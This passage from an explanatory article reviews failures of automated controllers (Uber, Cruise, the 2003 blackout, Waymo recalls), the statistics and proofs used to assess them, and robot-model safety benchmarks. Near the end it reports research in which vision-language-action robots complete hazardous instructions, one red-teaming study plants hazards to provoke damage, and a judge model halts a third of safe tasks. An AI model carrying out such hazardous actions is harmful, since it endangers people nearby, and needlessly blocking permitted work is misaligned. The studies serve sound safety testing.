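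At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away. It could have stopped with 32 metres to spare, enough to allow another 1.6 seconds of delay before braking. But the software took 2.7 seconds to determine that the woman was in the car's path, and by then only about 22 metres were left.

A separate design decision then delayed the braking. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing, so in an emergency the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The car covered almost 19 of the 22 metres in that second. The software then calculated that the braking it was allowed to use could not prevent a collision, and in that case it was designed only to sound a warning and slow the car gently. The car was travelling at 63 km/h just before it hit her.

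Harder braking would have helped even at that stage. Police estimated that the car could slow at 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared, on that road. At that rate, the car would have stopped in just under 21 metres from its speed 1.2 seconds before impact, ignoring the time that brakes take to respond. The actual stopping distance would have been longer, but the car would have been moving much more slowly at impact.

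The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing one. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, and to use the maximum permitted braking to soften a collision it could no longer avoid. Uber also stopped switching off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while the car drove itself. These changes addressed the faults in Tempe but could not rule out other ways of losing track of a person.

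### San Francisco, 2023: a frontal strike recorded as a side impact

On the evening of 2 October 2023, one of Cruise's driverless taxis moved off from a traffic light in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the signal. The Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h and threw her into the taxi's lane. The taxi also hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published a technical analysis of the crash in a regulatory filing. It had commissioned the analysis from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that investigates accidents.

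The first collision with the taxi was probably unavoidable by the time the woman fell into its lane. Until the Nissan struck her, the taxi's software had tracked both her and the Nissan accurately, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But the planning software checked only for conflicts with the taxi's own route. It didn't account for the possibility that two other road users might hit each other and one might land in front of the taxi.

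She landed in the taxi's path 0.78 seconds before it reached her, when it was 6.5 metres away. Braking could have prevented contact only if it had begun by then. The taxi began to brake 0.25 seconds before contact and hit her at 30 km/h. Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, since people typically need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

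What happened next is the clearer example of a controller misreading the physical world. The taxi correctly detected the impact, and its software then used the object's position just before contact to work out which part of the car was involved. The woman was lying in front of the car, but the lidar sensors detected only one raised leg, bent towards the neighbouring lane. The resulting track placed her beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact.

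The programmed response to a frontal impact of this kind would have been an emergency stop. The car had a milder response to a side impact, which was to pull over in the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software calculated that the taxi still had to move. The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after contact, then set off again a twentieth of a second later, reaching 12 km/h and dragging the woman about 6 metres.

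Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. About 3.8 seconds after contact, the traction control cut in because her body was resisting the car's motion. Two seconds later, the left rear wheel's rotation differed enough from that of the other wheels for the software to register a malfunction, which triggered an immediate stop. When the car came to rest, 8.8 seconds after it had first touched her, the software had still not identified a person underneath.

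Better recognition of pedestrians would not have prevented the dragging. After a collision, the software treated everything that wasn't a large vehicle as if it were a pedestrian, so the outcome depended on the position, not the label. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, even though the map was wrong, which shows how narrowly "fault" is usually defined. It also noted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

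A safety recall followed. Cruise lost its California permits to deploy driverless cars and to test them without a human operator, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

### Ohio, 2003: a state estimator and an alarm system

Control systems without neural networks can misread the physical world too. On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit parts of eight US states and Ontario. It affected an area with some 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand, according to the *Interim Report* (2003) on its causes. The software was conventional, and people made the decisions.

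Grid operators can't measure everything, so they use a program called a state estimator to fill in the rest. It finds the set of voltages *x* that minimizes the sum of ((*z* − *h*(*x*))/σ)² over all the meters, where *z* is a meter's reading, *h*(*x*) is the reading that a model of the grid predicts, and σ is that meter's usual error. The model has to list correctly which lines are in service. If it includes a line that has tripped (disconnected automatically), even the best-fitting voltages leave a large mismatch with the readings. In this respect the program is better than a classifier's confidence percentage, because the mismatch signals that something is wrong.

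It gave that warning at 12:15 pm. The Midwest ISO (MISO), which oversaw grid reliability across the region, had a model that showed a line in service when it was out. An analyst found the mistake, corrected it and had a good solution by 1 pm. To work on the problem, he had switched off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

Just after 2 pm, another line, in southern Ohio, touched a tree and tripped, but nobody updated the model. MISO's staff noticed at about 2:40 that the estimator wasn't running and restarted it, but it could not find a solution because the model still included the tripped line. At 3:09 a MISO operator told the engineer, wrongly, that the line was in service. A phone call to a neighbouring organisation about twenty minutes later established that it was out. The estimator was running normally again at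 4:04, two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

Meanwhile, alarm software at the utility FirstEnergy in northern Ohio stalled shortly after 2:14 pm, and the utility had no alarm to warn of that failure. When the main server went down at 2:41, the system moved the stalled program intact to the backup server, which went down 13 minutes later. This was a common-cause failure, since the transfer gave the backup the same problem. Technicians restarted the main server and saw all the expected programs running. The control room was still receiving no alarms, but the technicians did not ask the staff there whether any were coming through.

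Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of FirstEnergy's major lines hit overgrown trees and tripped. All three were within their limits, carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The operators received no alarm for any of the three trips.

The measurements were mostly fine, and FirstEnergy's system kept collecting valid data and sending it to its neighbours. One neighbour had phoned at 2:32 to say that a shared line had briefly tripped, but FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and set the report aside. More than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the alarm software, according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report by the industry's reliability body, NERC. By 3:46, the only step that might have prevented the blackout was cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of customers around Cleveland and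 Akron. It may already have been too late for that, and nobody tried it. Another line failed at 4:06 and the collapse spread.

MISO still considered its estimator under development that summer, and later completed it and put it into full operation. FirstEnergy had decided before the blackout to replace its control system. Those steps dealt with two immature or ageing tools, but a grid model still depends on a person or an automatic link to report each change to it.

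### Waymo and closed freeway lanes, 2026

The most recent failures involve Waymo, whose driverless fleet has the most complete public safety record of any. In June 2026, the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after some drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Such recalls usually involve a software update rather than a repair at a garage.

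The problem came back, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found that three Waymo cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on separate occasions. Another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. On 11 November the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The order still allowed them on city streets.

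Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. It was the company's second halt to freeway rides in California that year.

On 20 November Waymo announced two more recalls. They cover all 4,488 of its cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One is for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other is for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes. Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury connected with them. As of late November the closed-lane fault had no final fix, so the cars were staying off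 freeways. The fix for the police-signal fault may be further along, since The Machine Record cites a report that an update was already in use.

These failures are harder to place in the loop than the older ones. Waymo describes the closed-lane fault as arising in "unusual circumstances", which doesn't identify the step that went wrong. A closed lane has the same asphalt and often the same painted lines as an open one, and only cones, signs and parked trucks mark it as closed. The cars may have failed to detect those objects, misinterpreted them, or relied too heavily on a map that showed the lane as open. Each of these errors would need a different repair. The fault returned within five months, which suggests that the June recall addressed only some of the situations that lead cars into closed lanes.

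One partial solution is to correct the records directly. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules adopted in 2026 that let local emergency officials send manufacturers a temporary "do not enter" zone, which any driverless car already inside must leave. A car that receives this notice doesn't have to infer the closure from cones. But the power is for public safety incidents, so cars still have to recognize ordinary roadworks themselves. Even in an incident, it works only if an official knows about the problem and sends the notice in time.

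### Correct actions on a false picture

Most of the actions in these cases were sensible given what the software had computed or the operators could see. A car doesn't need to brake for a bicycle travelling along the next lane, a taxi should get out of the traffic after a minor knock on the side, and operators whose screens show a healthy grid have no reason to cut off 1,500 megawatts of customer demand. An engineer who tested only the decision step with these inputs might well have passed it.

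Uber's car is a partial exception. In the last 1.2 seconds before the crash, its software placed the woman in the car's path, but it still held back the brakes because its designers had relied on the human operator to handle emergencies.

In all three reconstructed cases, evidence against the false picture was available in time to be useful. Uber's software reclassified the woman at least half a dozen times in under five seconds, a strong sign that it had not identified her. Cruise's side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view, and a neighbouring utility was on the phone to FirstEnergy. But there was no rule for what to do when the evidence conflicted. The Cruise taxi did have such a rule for mismatched wheel speeds, which finally stopped it.

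## Can testing or proof show that an AI controller is safe enough?

Repairing the fault that caused a crash doesn't show how many other faults remain. Engineers can run the controller for a long time and count its failures, which works for failures that happen fairly often. They can also try to prove mathematically that it never behaves in certain ways, which works if someone can write down the requirements exactly. But the worst failures of a driverless car or a robot are usually rare, and many are hard to define.

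### How many clean hours a claim needs

Suppose a controller fails dangerously with probability *p* in any given hour, independently of what happened before. It gets through one hour cleanly with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* hours with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. To claim that the true rate is below *p*, an engineer has to rule out that a controller as bad as *p* simply had a lucky run. For a confidence of *C*, the run has to be so long that such luck had a probability of only 1 − *C*. Setting e^(−*np*) equal to 1 − *C* gives

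*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *p*

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the engineer needs 3/*p* hours without a failure. For 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the highest rate SIL 3 allows, that is 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years for one machine. A fleet of 4,000 machines running day and night could accumulate those hours in about ten months if nobody changed the controller and the fleet had no dangerous failures. A single dangerous failure would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

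The formula also works for separate attempts, not just hours. If a robot completes 1,000 benchmark trials without a failure, the result supports a failure rate below roughly 0.3% per trial. At a rate of 0.3%, a robot that did 100 such tasks a day would fail about twice a week.

Even the 0.3% figure holds only if the trials are independent and typical of real use. Having a robot lift the same mug from the same table a thousand times gives far less evidence than having it lift a thousand different mugs.

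### Why debugging and duplication don't shorten the wait

Engineers worked out these limits long before neural networks were used in driverless taxis. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability that the program runs for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and one chance in eleven of lasting another 10,000.

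Finding and fixing faults makes a system more reliable, but the gains shrink as testing continues. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that nearly twelve times as much testing had raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause any. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix may also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't is another long run without failures, which is a problem for anyone who retrains a network every few weeks.

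In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA consider an aircraft system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹. Its average time to failure would have to be 10¹⁰ hours. Even if engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

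Separate teams could instead write three versions of the program and use the majority answer. If each version gave a wrong answer once in a million executions, independently of the others, two would be wrong together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli point out that for very reliable programs, no practical test would reveal these excess joint failures. Versions that fail together once in 10 million hours would probably get through a century of testing without a joint failure, even if once in 10 million hours is a thousand times the rate that independence implies.

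According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at SIL 4, but another part of the standard recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving round the clock at an average of 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

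Showing that the cars are *safer* than human drivers takes much longer if the improvement is modest. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) works through RAND's example of cars that are 20% safer. They would have to drive about 5 billion miles to show it, and about 43 people would die in the process. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

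### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo's cars have now driven almost exactly the distance in RAND's first calculation, but in public service rather than in testing before release. According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles up to June 2026, regardless of fault, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Its cars had about 180 such crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had more than 1,000, an 82% reduction. Luck could not plausibly explain a difference this large.

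The comparison also depends on the human crash rate, which comes from police records for the places where Waymo operates, weighted towards the areas where its cars drive most. Because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, Waymo raised the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the correction. Waymo made no such correction for crashes in which an airbag went off, and it also found 82% fewer of those.

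Some outside evidence also supports this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles up to 2024, deciding case by case which incidents a person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer reportable crashes overall. The second figure varied widely between cities, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. The institute had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles driven. No other driverless car company discloses its mileage, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates.

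Together, these findings are good evidence that Waymo's fleet has injured fewer people on the surface streets of five cities than average drivers would have. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, because there are no good records of how far sober, attentive people drive. The benefit also varies by crash type. Waymo counted 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, and 88 rear-end crashes, compared with 169 expected.

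The record is weaker evidence about any particular version of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, objects in an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that the cars and their software keep changing, so the older miles may have been driven by a system that differs from the current one. Waymo replies that researchers commonly pool versions, and that splitting the data by version would leave too few miles for each.

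Human drivers have 0.21 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles on these streets. By the 3/*p* rule, a new release could show that it beats that rate with about 14 million miles free of such crashes, which a fleet driving millions of miles a week covers fairly quickly. Waymo's own past rate is roughly 0.01 per million miles. Ruling out that a new release is twice as dangerous as that would take about 150 million miles without such a crash, and by then the release would probably be long out of date. Waymo tests each release before using it and presents the crash data as a later check on that process, not as proof that the cars are "safe enough".

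Safety results from one place also may not apply to another. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so even the benchmark varies widely between cities. Waymo's service has spread to 14 cities, but its published comparison covers only five, none of which gets much snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also note that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. A safety claim about icy suburban roads would need separate evidence.

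The evidence is weakest for the most severe crashes. The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. That difference is clear, but Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths. At RAND's rate for human drivers, there would be about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even zero deaths over that distance would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is no higher.

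Crash counts also leave out dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody, such as the cars' entries into closed freeway lanes. They are little help in estimating how often a bad update might affect the whole fleet at once.

### Getting by with fewer miles

Bayesian methods reduce the test mileage required by using what engineers already know. An assessor starts with a *prior*, a degree of belief about the failure rate before the test, and updates it as results come in. In one example in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, this cuts the requirement from 275 million failure-free miles to 69 million.

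The saving comes from the assessor's initial confidence, as a simplified calculation shows. In this example, the assessor starts out 90% sure that the car almost never kills anyone and gives the other 10% to the possibility that it is as deadly as a human driver. A car that deadly would still have a 47% chance of completing 69 million miles without a death. After such a run, the odds in favor of the safer car rise from 90:10 to 90:4.7, so the assessor's confidence rises from 90% to 95%. An assessor who started at 50% would need about 270 million miles without a death to reach 95%, nearly as many as RAND's method requires.

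So the argument depends on whether anything justifies the 90%. The developers' past success is one possible justification, but a weak one. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after *n* successes in *n* projects, an observer with no prior opinion should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, but only if someone has shown that each of the ten is ultra-reliable and the eleventh project is similar. For software, they found no accepted way to measure this similarity.

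An assessor can hope that a simple reactor shutdown program contains no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules this out for driving software because it uses imperfect machine learning for a complex task. A favourable prior can also increase the number of test miles needed. In the 69-million-mile example, the cautious Bayesian method would require 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods if 43 deaths occurred. Every software version also still needs some testing on the road, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021).

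Simulation can reduce the amount of testing even more. The total failure rate is the sum, over all situations, of how often each one arises multiplied by how often the controller fails in it. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars once in a million miles, and the car fails to stop in at most 1% of those cases. That situation then contributes at most one failure per 100 million miles. Supporting this claim on real roads would take 300 million miles without such a failure. In a simulator, 300 runs of the situation without a failure are enough to support the 1% figure.

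This approach relies on new assumptions. The simulated child, cameras and brakes have to behave like real ones, the "once in a million miles" figure has to be right, and the 300 runs have to vary in the ways that real cases do. Zhao, Huang and colleagues note in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components* that test sets for image classifiers rarely vary this way.

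Waymo has too little road data to study deaths directly, so it has used simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the simulations covered only crashes that human drivers had. They left out crashes that only software would cause, such as one in which a car discards a pedestrian's path each time it reclassifies her.

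An estimate of total risk omits any situation that nobody thought of, however dangerous it is. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to look for such situations. One model reads a description of the machine, its requirements and its surroundings, and writes a scenario, such as an arrangement of obstacles. A second model criticises the scenario, the first revises it, and a simulator runs it. If the result is an edge case, a rare situation at the boundary of the operational design domain, the system creates similar scenarios. Otherwise it tries something new. In simulation, the system found more edge cases and hazards than the baseline methods, and it runs on a laptop.

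Engineers can fix the failures the search finds, and earlier work cited by Hodge and colleagues shows that even a crude simulator can expose bugs in a robot's navigation. But the search doesn't show how often the system would fail in use, because the models don't generate scenarios at their real-world frequencies. Hodge and colleagues also accept that the simulator has to represent reality accurately, and that the description of the domain may miss some possible scenarios.

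### Proving something about a neural network

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement for every input in some range, including inputs that nobody thought to test. Neural networks can be formally verified, as the example of a very small one shows.

Many neural networks consist of units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a network might have two such units and one input, *x*, between 0 and 1. The first unit receives *x*, the second receives *x* − 0.5, and the network's answer is the first output minus twice the second. Tests could cover only some of the infinitely many values of *x*, but a proof that the answer never exceeds 0.6 needs just two cases. If *x* is at most 0.5, the second unit outputs zero, so the answer is *x*, which is at most 0.5. If *x* is larger, the answer is *x* − 2(*x* − 0.5), or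 1 − *x*, which is less than 0.5.

The best-known real example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace it. Each network has 300 units that can be on or off, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a 91-digit number. Katz, Barrett and colleagues built a solver, described in *Reluplex* (2017), that splits a problem into cases only when necessary. They used it to prove, for example, that one of the networks always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. For a different requirement, the solver found an input for which a network gave the wrong advice.

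ACAS Xu suits this method because each network takes only five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, so "near and approaching from the left" can be written as a range of values. The proof doesn't show that the measured distance is right, or that a strong right turn avoids the collision. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, which may not match the real ones.

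Verification tools have improved a great deal since 2017, but neural networks have grown too. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reports severe difficulties in applying formal verification directly to large general-purpose models. One difficulty is the models' size, which faster solvers may help with, and the other is writing down what to prove.

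### Nobody can write down "pedestrian"

Proofs about ordinary code are getting easier to produce. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, once took about 20 person-years. Language models can now write many proofs of this kind, and a separate program checks them, so nobody has to trust a model's reasoning. People still have to check that each proved statement is the one they care about, but a statement such as "this program never crashes with a memory error on inputs up to this size" has an exact meaning. Proofs like these could rule out some faults in a driverless car, which contains plenty of ordinary code.

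A verifier cannot, however, check the network that processes the car's camera images against a requirement like "for every image that shows a pedestrian, report a pedestrian". An image is a list of millions of numbers, so the verifier would need an exact rule for which lists show a pedestrian, and nobody can write one. A rule about upright figures with two legs would miss people in wheelchairs and the woman lying in front of the Cruise taxi, and it would count a mannequin in a shop window as a pedestrian. Zheng and colleagues note that safety requirements concern objects and how they move rather than pixels.

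Researchers often prove something weaker, called *robustness*. They take a picture that a person has labelled and prove that no change to the pixels below a certain size alters the network's answer. This avoids having to define a pedestrian, but the proof covers only pictures almost identical to the first. If the pedestrian takes a step to the left, thousands of pixels change by large amounts, and the proof no longer applies. In the image collections that Zhao and colleagues discuss, pictures of different things are typically at least six times as far apart as the largest change a robustness check allows, so no proof covers many of the possible pictures in between. They also note that a network can be perfectly robust and still be wrong, for example if it answers "dog" to every picture.

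Zheng and colleagues want the network to produce an explicit list of objects, with positions, uncertainties and the conditions under which the list is reliable. Instead of trying to prove that the whole network is right, engineers could then try to prove things about the planning software that uses the list, for example that the car never drives into a person whose listed position is correct to within half a metre. This is an improvement because it separates what engineers can prove from what they have to measure.

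But the proof holds only when the list is right, and someone still has to show how often it is wrong. If the car is allowed to lose track of a person in its path at most once in 10 million hours, showing that it meets this limit by testing alone again takes about 30 million hours without a failure.

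## What do tests and standards cover for AI-controlled robots?

Factory engineers have long kept people away from robots, so the robots haven't needed to recognise them. An arm that welds car doors, for example, works behind a fence. If somebody opens the gate, a switch stops the arm regardless of how good its software is.

For robot arms that work without a fence, engineers may use *geofencing*, which confines the arm to a set area, or *power and force limiting*, which keeps it slow and weak enough that a collision does little harm. A moving part's energy is ½*mv*², so speed affects it more than mass does. A 10-kilogram part carries about 0.3 joules at 0.25 metres per second and 5 joules at 1 metre per second. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, incorporated an older document's force and pressure limits for contact with people, according to the unsigned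 website Humanoid Liability.

The emergency stop is the last defence. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. According to The Robot Report, a category 1 stop keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down, then cuts the power.

All these measures limit where the arm goes, how fast it moves and how hard it pushes. They are dependable because they don't need any information about the arm's task. But an arm that stays within every force limit can still put a power bank on a lit stove. Engineers can rule this out in advance for a robot that repeats one weld all day, because they have chosen its movement, whereas a vision-language-action (VLA) model chooses its own movements based on the instructions it is given.

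### From an instruction to a movement

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three components that modern vision-language-action (VLA) models share.

The *visual encoder* divides the camera image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers that represents its content. Developers usually take the encoder from a model trained on captioned images from the web. The *language backbone*, a large language model, combines those lists with the words of the instruction and sometimes the robot's joint positions. It links the word "sponge" to the yellow patches beside the tap.

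The *action decoder* then produces the movement, often as seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for whether it is open or closed. Some decoders pick each number from a fixed set of values, much as a chatbot picks its next word. Others calculate the numbers directly or refine random noise into a movement. The motors carry out the command, the camera takes a new picture and the cycle starts again.

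Many models predict a whole series of movements from a single picture. This makes the motion smoother, but the robot then moves for a while without responding to anything new. Large models are also slow. In one experiment described below, the model ran only twice a second. A gripper moving at half a metre per second would travel 25 centimetres between runs.

Older robots have separate software for perception, planning and control, so an engineer can check what the perception software detected before the planner uses it. A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns images into movements within a single network. It doesn't normally produce the explicit list of objects and positions that Zheng and colleagues want to base proofs on.

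VLA models learn their movements mostly by imitation. People steer a robot by remote control while the developers record the camera images and the operator's movements. One collection holds about a million such demonstrations from 22 types of robot. Training teaches the model to give the operator's movements a higher probability. It does this by minimising the sum of −log π(*a* | *o*, *l*) over all the recorded steps, where π is the probability that the model gives to the operator's movement *a* after the observations *o* and the instruction *l*. A movement given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one given 0.1 adds 2.3. The formula has no term for harm, so the model learns to hold back only if the demonstrations include people holding back.

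### Safe and unsafe versions of the same scene

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested in *HazardArena* whether VLA models hold back from dangerous actions anyway, perhaps because their language backbone has learned from the web that metal doesn't belong in a power socket. The results of such a test are hard to interpret, because a robot that fails to put something into a socket may have refused, or it may have tried and missed.

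Chen and colleagues therefore built their scenes in matched safe and unsafe versions. In one pair, the robot inserts an object into a harmless slot or a power socket. In another, it puts a power bank on a tray or a stove. The two movements in each pair are about equally hard, so a model that can do the safe task has the skill to do the unsafe one. The 51 scenarios cover seven hazard categories: food, property, chemicals, privacy, fire, personal injury and electricity.

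In simulation, the team tested four models on ten pairs covering all seven categories. They trained the models on 1,000 demonstrations of the safe tasks and none of the unsafe ones. As training went on, the models got better at both the safe and the unsafe tasks. By the end, the most capable model, π0, completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the unsafe ones.

Completion rates understate the problem, because a robot can fumble at the last moment. Chen and colleagues also recorded how often a model "committed", meaning that it reached a position where harm was imminent. π0 did so in 61% of the unsafe runs, nearly twice as often as it completed them. Ranking models by completion rate can even put them in the wrong order. In the power socket task, a model called NORA finished slightly less often than VLA-Adapter (34% against 36%) but committed far more often (62% against 46%), so its lower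 completion rate reflected less skill rather than more caution.

The team then repeated part of the experiment with π0 on a real robot arm. They used a soft mannequin in place of a baby and harmless stand-ins for the hazards, and an operator stood by with an emergency stop. They tested each instruction 100 times. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot completed the task, first after training on safe tasks only and then after *refusal training*, which is explained below.

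| Task | Safe version | Unsafe version | Safe version, refusal training | Unsafe version, refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand something to a baby | 89 | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| Insert something into an outlet | 33 | 25 | 33 | 1 |
| Discard a cigarette | 37 | 33 | 55 | 0 |
| Mix cleaning products | 29 | 17 | 31 | 1 |
| Discard valuables | 42 | 41 | 35 | 0 |
| Average | 46.0 | 39.6 | 47.4 | 0.4 |

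For refusal training, software generates demonstrations in which the robot receives an unsafe instruction, begins to move and then returns to its resting position. The developers mix these with an equal number of ordinary demonstrations. On the real arm, this training cut the number of hazardous tasks the robot completed from 198 in 500 trials to 2, while its performance on safe tasks barely fell.

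The effect is very large, but the refusal examples came from the same scenario templates as the test. The result shows that a VLA model can learn to refuse hazards its developers anticipated, and is much weaker evidence that it would refuse others. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs that look almost alike, such as handing a baby one object rather than another. The real arm made no such mistakes in 100 trials, though that is still consistent with a true error rate of almost 3%.

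Chen and colleagues also tried leaving the model unchanged and adding a second AI model to judge each scene and freeze the robot if necessary. The judge caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, but it missed every property hazard and stopped the robot in a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. Its successes suggest that general vision-language models contain much of the relevant knowledge. Chen and colleagues suspect that training on movements suppresses this knowledge or fails to connect it to what the robot does.

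### Clumsy models and capable models

A robot can also do harm during a reasonable task, as when it brushes against a hot surface while lifting a pot. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this with 13 categories. Five are physical: too much force, too much heat, getting too close to an obstacle or edge, two arms getting too close to each other, and doing things in a dangerous order. Four cover bad instructions, from ambiguous to malicious, and four cover poor vision, such as changed lighting or a partly hidden object.

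The researchers build the physical categories into 66 simulated scenarios and also vary the wording and the camera image. They sort every run by whether the robot finished the task and whether it broke a safety limit. The table below shows the results for the four models with complete scores, as percentages of all runs except in the last column.

| Model | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Share of failures that were unsafe |
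|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 42 | 6 | 37 | 15 | 29 |
| RDT | 30 | 10 | 34 | 26 | 43 |
| DP | 24 | 10 | 34 | 32 | 48 |
| ACT | 20 | 12 | 31 | 37 | 54 |

The weakest model broke a safety limit in 49% of its runs, compared with 21% for the strongest. When the weaker models failed, they failed more dangerously than the stronger ones. The four models differ in design, so skill may not explain the whole difference, but the trend is steady across all of them.

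Heat was the hardest physical hazard. The strongest model completed 35% of the heat tasks safely, and the weakest 12%. Rearranging the scene or degrading the camera image made all the tested models less safe. Rewording the instruction made little difference unless the new wording was ambiguous or hostile. Lyu and colleagues also measured how long a robot spent near danger. In one run, it lifted a pot successfully but spent 62% of the time inside a hazard margin, which a count of successes would not show.

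In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a hazard to ordinary scenes, left the instruction unchanged and searched for arrangements in which the robot would do damage. They found such arrangements in most cases for all six models they tested. The more capable models were generally more susceptible, which seems to contradict Lyu and colleagues.

Both findings can be true. A more skilled robot knocks into fewer things by accident, but it also reaches the objects around its task more reliably, including a dangerous one that somebody has placed among them. The HazardArena results fit this explanation, since the models got better at harmful tasks as they got better at harmless ones. More capable models will probably cause fewer accidents of this kind, but these results give little reason to expect them to refuse a harmful instruction unless someone trains them to.

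Two of the three studies included physical robots. Chen and colleagues ran five families of tasks on a real arm. Zhang and colleagues did a much smaller check, with ten trials for each of three tasks, and the unsafe behaviour also appeared there. Lyu and colleagues worked only in simulation.

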